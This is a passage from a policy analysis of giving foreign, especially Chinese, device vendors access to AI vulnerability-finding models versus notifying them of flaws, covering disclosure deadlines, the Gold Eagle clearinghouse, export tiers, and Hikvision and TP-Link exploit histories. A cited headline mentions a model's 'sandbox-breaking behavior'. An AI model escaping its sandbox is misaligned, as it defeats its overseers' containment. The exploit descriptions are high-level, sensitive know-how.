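In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, adds a commercial reason for vendors to fix what they find. She argues that once models like Mythos are common, customers everywhere will be able to find planted or neglected flaws, and a company that refuses to fix one so that its government keeps access will permanently lose their trust. She is writing about import bans rather than early access, and she thinks China would have to drop its rule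 that companies report flaws to the government first. The argument is weaker for home routers, because few people who buy a cheap one will ever scan it. Schneider, who published her article, also noted that a newer model might create exploits that an older one can't find, and that Chinese vendors keep sending out updates that would need checking.

In the weeks between finding a flaw and fixing it, the vendor's government could use the flaw against the vendor's foreign customers. For devices that accept remote updates, that government can already take the more direct route of ordering the vendor to put spying code into a signed update. Using an accidental flaw is easier to deny, so early access still adds some risk. But that risk is limited to products the vendor already controls, and the fix would reach all of its customers who update. An unrestricted account would extend the risk to everyone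 else's products.

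## Scanning foreign code and notifying the vendor instead

Under notification, the AI model stays with the American company and the vendor gets only the results. For example, someone with access to a strong model obtains the code of a Chinese router, scans it and confirms that a flaw is real. They find a contact at the vendor, send a report, wait for a patch, check that it works and publish the details. Security researchers worked this way long before AI, and companies like Apple and Microsoft are used to it, but almost every step is harder when the vendor is in a rival state.

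### Getting the code

Open-source code is easy to scan because anyone can download it, including code that Chinese or Russian programmers maintain. To scan a closed router or camera, the researcher has to buy the device or find an update file, extract the firmware and perhaps break its encryption. The model then has to work from compiled code. License terms often forbid this kind of reverse engineering, and the vendor could sue in its home courts, which would worry any researcher whose employer does business there.

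Anthropic's own scanning would mostly stop at this point. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, but closed software only where the company has "appropriate authorization to conduct security research", which presumably means the vendor's permission. A camera maker in Hangzhou that gave permission could also supply its source code, which would improve the scan. But that would be very close to a supervised session and would raise the same worries about handing source code to an American company.

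OpenAI sets itself fewer limits. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers commercial software, such as products it uses in its own operations. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, regularly examines closed-source software from Apple and Samsung.

Glasswing partners could in principle also do some of the scanning, now that Anthropic lets them tell outsiders what they find. Quartz (2026) reported that partners had wanted the earlier confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them if their involvement became known. Anthropic still forbids testing systems without permission, and it is unclear whether buying a router gives the buyer the right to scan its firmware. A partner like Cisco also competes with Huawei and has little reason to spend its engineers' time on Huawei's routers.

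### Confirming the flaw and finding someone to tell

A model's finding can be wrong, so somebody has to reproduce it, which for firmware may mean testing it on the device. Six outside security firms review the findings from Anthropic's open-source scans. By November 2, 2026, they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step". At OpenAI, a security engineer checks each report before it goes out.

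Trust between finder and vendor can make reporting flaws much faster. While Anthropic was confirming its first flaw in the Firefox browser, Claude found fifty more inputs that made Firefox crash. A researcher at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one. Anthropic would probably hesitate to do the same for a Chinese vendor, since an unchecked list could include serious flaws that nobody outside the vendor had assessed.

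The report then has to reach an engineer. A large vendor such as Huawei has a security team to handle it, while a maker of cheap cameras may have only a sales contact. The report may arrive in a language that nobody there reads well. A model can translate the report, but the vendor's questions about a subtle memory error need translating too.

American export rules make an exception for vulnerability disclosure, but a company's lawyers might still fear that helping a sanctioned firm test its patch counts as a service that sanctions prohibit. The safest course is to email the firm once and stop there, which rarely gets difficult flaws fixed.

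### Deadlines

For flaws it reports before January 1, 2027, Anthropic gives vendors and maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports sent from that date on. The company argues that the 90-day window was based on the assumption that others were unlikely to find the same flaw, but a flaw that one model can find is now increasingly likely to turn up in another model's scan.

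Google's Project Zero used to allow vendors 90 days to patch a flaw and users 30 more to install the patch. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, even if the vendor hasn't fixed them, and will shorten that period in two stages, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. Willis (2025) announced that Big Sleep would join a trial in which Project Zero publicly names the vendor and the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. The new deadlines therefore probably also apply to Big Sleep.

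| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in late 2026 | 90 days | None fixed | 90 days |
| Planned deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, from January 1, 2027 | None announced | 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | May publish | 7 days, under a separate Google policy |
| Vendor doesn't answer | Tells an outside coordinator after 30 days (15 from January) | May publish or tell other bodies | Publishes at the deadline |
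| Different terms by country | No | No | No |

So a vendor in Shenzhen formally gets the same terms as one in San Jose, but all of these companies have some discretion. Anthropic can depart from its timeline for a "compelling security-related reason". OpenAI can report a flaw to CERTs or to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, "in addition to, or instead of," the vendor. In some circumstances, it could tell the US government about a flaw in a Chinese router and never tell the manufacturer.

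Project Zero, by contrast, sends reports directly to whoever has to write the fix. By default, it declines to share them with anyone else, and it asks vendors not to pass them on unnecessarily. A Chinese vendor legally required to report flaws to its government couldn't fully honor that request.

Deadlines seem to make vendors fix flaws faster. Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) says that vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of its reported flaws under deadline. Before it set deadlines, many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. Most of these vendors were willing to deal with Google, so the results may not apply to a small device maker in a rival state.

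The newer Google policy may suit distant vendors better than the old one. Under the old policy, Project Zero and a vendor often had to exchange several messages before they agreed whether a flaw was fixed. This would be even harder with a closed Chinese camera, because the researcher has to obtain the new firmware, unpack it and test it, perhaps on several models. The publication date no longer depends on that agreement, so nobody has to negotiate it across a language barrier. A short deadline also limits how long the vendor's government could quietly use a reported flaw before it is published.

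The danger is that Google or Anthropic will publish a router flaw that nobody has fixed. Project Zero used to argue that this barely helped attackers, since turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort. That argument has become weaker. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, assumes that attackers can now exploit a flaw almost as soon as a patch reveals it, and a detailed report gives them at least as much information as a patch. She responds that attackers are also more likely to find the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects users less than it used to. A network administrator who reads the report can at least take the router offline, but a family using the same router at home will probably never hear about it.

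### Few public cases

Little public evidence shows how Chinese or Russian vendors respond when an AI company reports a flaw to them. As of November 3, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists Apple, Samsung, Microsoft, Adobe, Oracle and the Linux kernel's maintainers among the recipients of the team's 2026 reports, but no vendor based in China or Russia. The page also doesn't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

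Anthropic's public dashboard covers only open-source software, so a flaw in a Hikvision camera couldn't appear there. Anthropic also hides the names of affected projects until the disclosure window closes, and most entries are still only hashes. Some of them may well concern Chinese or Russian projects. Other researchers may also have used AI to find flaws in closed products from these countries, and their reports can stay private for years. But anyone who proposes notifying Chinese router makers instead of giving them early access has to rely mostly on experience with human researchers.

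### Gold Eagle

Someone who finds a flaw but doesn't want to deal with the vendor directly might use a government channel. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the order put the Treasury secretary in charge, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War (through the head of the National Security Agency) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the head of CISA). AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

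The clearinghouse is also supposed to coordinate scanning, so that companies don't all search the same code. CISA describes Gold Eagle as software that takes in reports of flaws, checks that the flaws are real, and removes duplicate reports. The agencies have given little detail on how the software checks flaws or recognizes duplicates. Cybersecurity Dive described the public information as limited, most of it coming from the order itself.

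Duplicate reports have become a burden. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bug bounty program now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. If a hundred companies scan the same component with similar models, one clearinghouse could spare the component's maintainer most of the duplicates.

Gold Eagle passes validated flaws on through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CISA already used VINCE for ordinary coordinated disclosure and still tells people to use it for that. Anyone can submit a report anonymously, or leave contact details and join the discussion with the vendor, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

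It is less clear whether a foreign vendor can receive a report this way. The White House's announcement mentions "American critical infrastructure companies" and open-source partners. Mondaq lists software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure as recipients of the validated information, without limiting the vendors to American ones. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page cites a legal power to receive information about flaws "relating to critical infrastructure". That power depends on where a flaw could do damage, so it would seem to cover a Chinese camera in an American power station, but it's harder to see how it covers a Chinese router used only in Kenya.

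A Chinese vendor can therefore probably receive reports through Gold Eagle if its products matter to the United States, but the government has not publicly promised to send them. The clearinghouse also sets priorities. In August CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of the flaws most likely to affect critical systems, so flaws in a cheap home camera may rank low.

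The NSA's role creates another problem, because the agency spies on foreign networks and could find a flaw in a Huawei router useful. A vendor in Shenzhen would have reason to wonder whether the NSA had used a flaw before the report arrived, or had kept back others. There is no public evidence that Gold Eagle does this, but a Chinese company may doubt assurances from Washington. Direct reports from Anthropic or Google would avoid some of that suspicion.

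### Chinese reports on Western code

Notification went in the other direction in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 and said that GLM models, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The oldest dated back to 1981, according to Antipov's *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects, so American companies were among those with code to fix.

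Z.ai tracks these flaws in a public Security Disclosure Ledger. At the time of the announcement, 53 were public, and the other 2,383 were under embargo while Z.ai notified developers and they prepared fixes. Z.ai says experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. The ledger also shows who submitted the flaws, and noze's *GLM-5.3* counted 1,364 from the company Clouditera Security and 325 from a laboratory at Tsinghua University. Antipov classed 107 of the flaws as critical and 990 as high severity, while My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* described the same 1,097 as "medium-to-high-severity".

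Western maintainers were now in the same position as a Chinese vendor would be if it were notified of flaws in its code. They could get reports from a company in a rival state without applying for access to its model, and might wonder who else in China had already seen the reports. Open source makes this easier to accept, because a maintainer can check a report against public code without having to trust the sender.

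Z.ai also delayed publishing the model's weights (its parameters). It gave selected security partners access first and said it would publish the weights about two weeks after the announcement on August 14, using the time to do more safety testing and strengthen its safeguards. This gave the partners a head start, though a shorter one than Anthropic gives its Glasswing partners. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a WIRED article, quotes the company acknowledging "clear dual-use risks".

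Two weeks is very little time to fix 2,383 flaws. Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws is about twice as long, and critics already call that too short. Once the weights are out, Z.ai can't withdraw them, and anyone can run GLM-5.3 on the same 269 projects to look for the same flaws. The danger is somewhat smaller because GLM-5.3 seems to be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. By Z.ai's own figures, it slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding and confirming flaws, but scored 54.4 percent to Mythos 5's 78 percent on a test of building attacks. Nobody had independently verified these results when Baptista and Chen reported them.

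### More reports than engineers

Anthropic's dashboard shows how slowly reports turn into patches. By November 2 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported. Some reports were only days old, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, so a few were probably false alarms. It also had many confirmed flaws that it didn't yet have the capacity to report.

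Large companies also struggle to fix flaws quickly. Of the 2026 reports on Google Project Zero's list that vendors had resolved, about two thirds took more than 30 days. Six reports were past their 90-day deadline, and five of these concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. A camera maker with three firmware engineers has little chance of meeting a deadline that Google sometimes misses.

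When Project Zero asked vendors about a shorter deadline, the vendors warned that companies unable to meet it might stop trying, or might prioritize Project Zero's reports over worse flaws found by others. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reported that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears maintainers will burn out and quit.

Anthropic has not kept to its own deadlines. VulnCheck noticed in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic said high- and critical-severity flaws were still overdue for publication and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers, but a vendor that expects extensions has less reason to fix flaws quickly.

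The sender can make vulnerability reports easier to handle. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace before it sends many reports to one project, and it includes a suggested patch when it has the source code and its tools can produce one. Critical open-source projects can also apply for OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans their code with Anthropic's strongest models and sends them the findings. This is already a form of notification, although the findings don't go through human review and the new disclosure deadlines don't apply to them.

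Much of this help is unavailable for closed firmware because outsiders can rarely write the patch. Suppose a scan of one camera finds 200 flaws. If the finder reports them all at once, all the deadlines expire together. If it reports ten a month, the last ones arrive after more than a year and a half, and another model will probably have found many of them by then. The finder would have to start with the worst flaws and accept that some of the others will leak or go unfixed.

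A Chinese vendor can automate some of this work by using GLM-5.3 to check the reports, write patches and look for the same mistake in its other products. Z.ai also offers a scanning service called OpenVuln. A large company with good engineers could probably handle a steady flow of reports this way, but it could also find many of the flaws before an American company reported them. Outside reports would help small vendors that never scan their own code the most, but those vendors are also the least able to deal with a long list of flaws.

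## Sorting countries into access tiers

A system of country tiers would use a published list of countries to determine whether a company's engineers got the AI model, a limited version of it, or only reports about flaws in their own products. The United States wrote country tiers into its export rules for AI chips but dropped them before exporters had to comply.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. As Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains, it required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country.

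The first tier contained the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these places could buy chips almost freely. The third tier contained China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes, and BIS would normally refuse chip sales to them. The second tier contained all other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

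Each second-tier country could import about 50,000 top-end chips in total through 2027, not counting small orders. A company could get around this cap by showing BIS that its buildings, networks and staff met certain security standards, which made it a *validated end user*. The Paypers' *BIS publishes an IFR on AI model weights* describes two kinds. A "universal" user had to come from a first-tier country and could build data centers in much of the world, but could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country. A "national" user could come from the second tier and had a separate, larger allowance for a particular country.

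The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models. Open-weight models were exempt. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a first-tier country could receive closed weights without an individual license if they stored them securely and outside the third tier. A French company could therefore have kept such a model in Morocco, a second-tier country, because eligibility depended more on where a company was based than on where its servers were.

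Most of the rule would have taken effect for exporters on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS promised to issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

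### Narrower rules since then

BIS has since dealt with particular countries and buyers one at a time. In July 2026, the regulations still contained the worldwide license requirement, but BIS enforced it only for some groups of countries and for companies, "wherever located", whose head office or ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*).

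The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy for China. Officials now judge sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. Under the new policy, shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American lab must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users who are located or have parent companies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places.

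In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of close partners, but only government agencies and companies on a published list can get advanced chips without a license. For a company in the UAE, being listed now matters at least as much as the country's tier. The list includes two Emirati AI companies, which must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. Others can ask to join, and BIS weighs their "compliance capabilities and track record".

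### Translating the rule to bug-hunting

A chip cap limits what a buyer can do because ten thousand chips can train a bigger model than a thousand can. The value of security flaws depends less on how many a buyer finds. One serious flaw in a popular router may be worth more to a spy agency than a thousand minor ones, and finding it might take only a few queries. A query limit would therefore do more against distillation and mass scanning than against a determined attacker with one target.

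Limiting what a company can scan would do more, so a second-tier vendor might get access to scan only its own code. An independent firm, like the lab in the chip rule, could check that the vendor uploads nothing else. Monitoring also works better for a hosted model than for chips, because Anthropic can close an account in minutes, while nobody can easily get a chip back from another country. But after the account is closed, the vendor would still know about any flaws it had already found.

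Access to scanning products could be a middle tier. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organizations, can use the restricted model Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the vetting program. Claude Security scans code and tracks whether anyone has fixed the flaws. Anthropic also lets approved firms build defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. The government of a second-tier country might accept a product like that more readily than a ban.

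A verified defender would take the place of the validated end user, and Anthropic has already set out much of what such a defender must show. An organization applying for Defense Access, the lowest level, submits its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and confirms that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access also needs proof of its standing, such as the right to assign CVE numbers, a recent credit for finding a flaw, or full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. At most 75 people per organization can use that level.

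A big Chinese vendor could probably meet several of these requirements, but meeting them wouldn't show whether its government could demand the findings. A country tier would give a rough answer. A better one might come from having the applicant name everyone who will receive the findings, including engineers at a foreign parent company, as in the chip rule's list of remote users. That would still depend on the applicant telling the truth, which a secret order from its government might forbid.

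The control on weights matters more for where the model runs than for vendors, because the AI companies keep the weights and let customers use the model remotely. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that approved American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. A first-tier government might one day want a similar arrangement in its own territory.

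Public proposals for ranking countries are much less detailed than this. In November the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said Australia should get priority access to the most capable American AI tools. She also said Washington had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* also quotes David Wroe of the Australian organization Good Ancestors, who welcomed her comments but understood why Americans want to be careful.

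The Five Eyes alliance would make an odd first tier for software security. Its members trust each other with secrets, which helps limit the risk of leaks, but the alliance leaves out Japan and South Korea, whose companies make many of the world's phones, chips and cameras. Trahan's proposal, as reported, also doesn't cover what countries in lower tiers would get.

### Americans first, then allies

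Washington already has a rough, unpublished order of access. The clearest evidence is who got each new model and when.

After the June 2026 directive cut off foreigners, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 on June 26 to more than 100 companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). All of them were American (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The controls ended four days later, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about restoring its international partners' access, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026).

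Mythos 5.1 followed the same pattern. In September it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and Anthropic did not give it to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI that month to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. An administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee, in a letter quoted by Mint, that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

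The official's reason makes sense for software that only Americans use, but less so for a router sold in both Ohio and Manchester. The same patch protects users in both places, and British testers might have helped find the flaw sooner.

The June directive cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, within two weeks of the expansion that had reportedly given it access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as blocking allies from the strongest models while criticizing Europe for lacking a robust AI industry of its own.

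Access has become easier since October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened Mythos 5.1 to qualifying applicants on October 6, and the requirements don't list eligible countries. Three weeks later Interact Software, a company with offices in New York and Manchester, announced that it had Defense Access (Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). The UK institute was also one of the outside testers of the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, though American officials may have reviewed it first. The order has mostly meant a delay of weeks or months for allies, while no end date has been announced for Chinese vendors.

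The White House's list of "trusted partners" is harder to understand. The executive order that called for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other partners get them. It also lets developers work with the government to choose those partners, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. Compliance is voluntary, but Mondaq warns that developers may find it hard to refuse. Quartz (2026), relaying CNBC, reported that Gold Eagle would get the authority to decide who receives new models, which would extend its role well beyond handling flaw reports.

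Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. It hasn't published criteria for partners either. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A foreign company that isn't admitted can't tell whether the reason was its nationality, owners or security, or whether officials never considered it.

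### One camera, three companies

Suppose a camera maker in Hangzhou owns a subsidiary in the Netherlands, which sells and supports its cameras in Europe. An independent Indian company buys the same cameras, puts its own name on them and sells them to shops in India. All the cameras run the same firmware and have the same flaw. Using the Diffusion Rule's country lists, the three companies would end up in these tiers:

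| | By its own headquarters | By ownership | By location of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera maker in Hangzhou | Third | Third | All three |
| Dutch subsidiary | First | Third | Mostly first |
| Indian reseller | Second | Second | Second |

Sorting companies by their own headquarters would give the Dutch subsidiary first-tier access, and it could then send everything it found to Hangzhou. Sorting by ownership prevents this, which is why both BIS and Anthropic look at who owns a company.

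But sorting by ownership gives strange results too. Under the January 2026 chip rule, the maker in Hangzhou could have its application for H200 chips judged case by case, while its Dutch subsidiary would face a presumption of denial. For security tools that would be the wrong way round. The subsidiary would be the safer of the two to give a supervised scan, because Dutch courts and inspectors can reach its staff and servers.

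The Indian reseller looks like the easiest applicant to approve, since Indian companies already take part in Anthropic's programs and this one has no Chinese owner. The tiers would therefore give the tool to the reseller instead of the maker, even though the reseller can't repair the camera without the source code and the signing key. It could run the model on the compiled firmware, probably with worse results, and would then have to ask the maker in Hangzhou for a fix. The maker would still learn about the flaw, but later and from a company that can't answer its engineers' questions.

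Sorting vendors by where their users are puts a maker with customers in every tier into all of them. If it received the terms of the highest tier in which it has many customers, a Chinese company could gain full access to Mythos by selling enough cameras in Rotterdam, and American officials would not agree to that. The same test works well for deciding whom to notify of a flaw, because a flaw in a Rotterdam shop's camera is a good reason to tell the maker, wherever the maker is.

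### How predictable tiers would be

The best argument for tiers is that companies could plan around them. A Polish router maker could look up its country, see what it had to prove and start collecting the documents. A vendor in Shenzhen would know it wasn't getting the model and could spend its money on something else. Both would be better off than they are with an unpublished list. Tiers would also spare AI companies from judging every foreign legal system themselves.

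A published list of tiers would help only if Washington kept to it, and the record of chip controls makes that look less certain. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months. The UAE, which was in the rule's second tier, now has a special status that depends on named companies, and officials have reversed the default for some sales to China. Allies' access to AI models has been little more reliable. When the government cut off foreign users in June, it already had a program for exporting American AI systems to its partners. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that removing the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that the strategy behind that program no longer mattered to decision makers. Kerry likewise called in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*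 (2026) for a more coherent and transparent policy.

Tiers can also misplace countries that aren't considered adversaries. Tech Newsday named 14 countries in Glasswing's June expansion, and all but India and Switzerland had been in the Diffusion Rule's first tier. Anthropic evidently found organizations in those two countries worth including, but under a strict reading of the old list they would have received worse terms than companies in Spain.

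How much these errors matter depends on what the tiers are used to decide. A company's home country is a rough but reasonable guide to which government can give it secret orders, so it is relevant to decisions about tool access, but it is a poor guide to who gets hurt when the company's software fails. If vendors in third-tier countries are denied the model but still receive the usual flaw reports, they can fix what others find, and their customers in Rotterdam and Mumbai get the patch. If those vendors are denied all contact, the flaw stays in those customers' cameras too.

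## How exposed the world is to flaws in Chinese-made devices

The potential benefit of any form of inclusion depends on how many people use the devices and how many of them would install a patch. Estimates of the number of users differ widely, and the number who would install a patch is often low.

### Counting the devices

Estimates of TP-Link's share of the American router market range from under 10 percent to 65 percent. The high figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, but reports differ on what it measures. Fortune (2024) quoted it as the share of American homes and small businesses that use TP-Link routers, while CE Pro's *The U.S. Government Might Ban TP-Link Routers* gives it as a share of sales, up from about 20 percent in 2019 to as much as 65 percent by 2025. People keep routers for years, so a company with a fifth of sales in 2019 could hardly have been in two thirds of homes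 by 2024. Krebs on Security gives an estimate of 50 percent among home users and small businesses. TP-Link puts its share of residential Wi-Fi routers in North America at under 10 percent, citing the market research firm Dell'Oro, according to Tom's Hardware's *TP-Link routers face potential U.S. ban over alleged China-related national security concerns*.

Part of the gap may come from whether estimates count the routers that internet providers supply to subscribers, since leaving them out would make TP-Link's share look much bigger. TP-Link's routers are cheap, so its share of revenue is probably smaller than its share of routers sold. The company also has a reason to prefer low numbers now that officials want to ban its products. But even if only one in twenty American households has a TP-Link router, that is more than six million homes.

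Hikvision has 40 percent of the world camera market, according to Securin's *Security Management*, which gives no method for the figure. Counts of devices reachable from the open internet are more reliable. Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, showed about 3 million from Hikvision, according to the security company Rapid7. *Hikvision Security Cameras Potentially Exposed to Remote Code Execution* (Bruneau, 2021) put the number at over 3.2 million. These counts miss cameras behind a firewall, so the total must be higher. Dahua, the other big Chinese camera maker, usually ranks second in the world.

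Telecom equipment is less visible to the public, because carriers buy it and their customers rarely know who made it. Dell'Oro has estimated in recent years that Huawei receives around 30 percent of worldwide telecom equipment revenue and ZTE around 10 percent. Much of that revenue comes from China, so their average share elsewhere is lower, but it varies widely. American carriers now buy almost nothing from either company, while Huawei is commonly estimated to have supplied about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much of their equipment is already in use, because a base station can run for a decade.

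### A camera flaw from 2021

CVE-2021-36260, a flaw in Hikvision cameras, shows how far a patch can spread. The flaw was in the small web server that lets owners manage a camera from a browser. The server put text from incoming messages into a system command without checking it properly, so anyone who could reach the camera could add their own commands and take full control without a password. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A researcher known as Watchful IP discovered it, according to CPO Magazine's *Over 80,000 Hikvision Cameras With an Critical Exploited Vulnerability Exposed Online*.

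The first stage went reasonably well. GCVE (2021), a public database of flaws, lists the CVE number as reserved on July 8, 2021, and Hikvision published an advisory and fixes that September. But Rapid7 noted that Hikvision was still changing its list of affected versions on December 31, so an owner who checked in September may have wrongly concluded that a camera was safe. Securin also found that popular scanning tools such as Nessus and Qualys couldn't detect the flaw.

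Attackers were quick to exploit the flaw. CPO Magazine dates the first attacks to October 2021, and Bruneau recorded probes for vulnerable cameras on November 15. In December, criminals used the flaw to add cameras to Moobot, a *botnet* (a network of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker) that floods its targets with traffic. In January 2022, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use and gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix it.

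In July 2022, ten months after the fix came out, the security company Cyfirma examined a sample of 285,000 Hikvision web servers on the internet. More than 80,000 of them, or 28 percent, were still vulnerable, SecurityWeek reported. Only some models had the flaw, so the share of affected cameras without the patch was probably higher.

SecurityWeek lists about 12,700 vulnerable cameras in China, 10,000 in the United States, 7,300 in Vietnam, 4,800 in Britain and 3,000 in Ukraine. Security Affairs gives almost the same figures for the first three countries, but as counts of all the Hikvision products in the sample, vulnerable or not. Either way, at most one in six of the vulnerable cameras was in China, so most of the people who would have gained from a better patch lived elsewhere.

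Sellers on Russian-speaking hacking forums offered ways into company networks through the cameras, according to HKCERT's *Over 80,000 exploitable Hikvision cameras exposed online*. Cyfirma suspected that Chinese hacking groups were also interested in them. Attackers were still trying to use the flaw on October 24, 2026, when the Shadowserver Foundation's decoy machines logged 188 connections from such attempts, according to GCVE. Because automated scanning takes little effort, this count doesn't show how many real cameras remain vulnerable.

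Early access would probably do the most good for products that haven't shipped yet. If Hikvision's engineers had used a good AI model to find the flaw before selling the cameras, no owner would have needed to install a patch. For cameras already installed, a model could have shortened the weeks-long gap between the report and the patch, but the owners who ignored the patch in September would presumably have ignored it in July too.

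### Hijacked routers

Hackers from both China and Russia have built networks out of TP-Link routers. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes a botnet made up mostly of these routers. Microsoft believes someone in China set it up and ran it. The botnet had about 8,000 active devices on average, and about a fifth of them were trying passwords on accounts at other organizations at any given time. In about 80 percent of cases, it made only one attempt per account per day, which made it hard to notice. Microsoft believes several Chinese groups used the stolen passwords. One of them, Storm-0940, sometimes used passwords on the day they were stolen. It is known for targeting governments, law firms, think tanks and defense companies in North America and Europe.

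TP-Link's *Technical News and Reports about Quad 7 (7777) Botnet aka CovertNetwork-1658* explains how the attackers got into the routers. One flaw, CVE-2023-50224, let them read a file that contained the router's login details. They then logged in and used a second flaw, in the parental controls page, to run their own programs. This worked only if the owner had turned on access to the router's settings page from the internet, which TP-Link leaves off by default.

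TP-Link calls the second flaw "known" and links to a page about it on the website of OpenWrt, a project that makes replacement software for routers. But TP-Link also says nobody had reported the flaw to it. If that is right, an email to the company might have been enough to get the flaw fixed before the botnet existed, without any AI tools.

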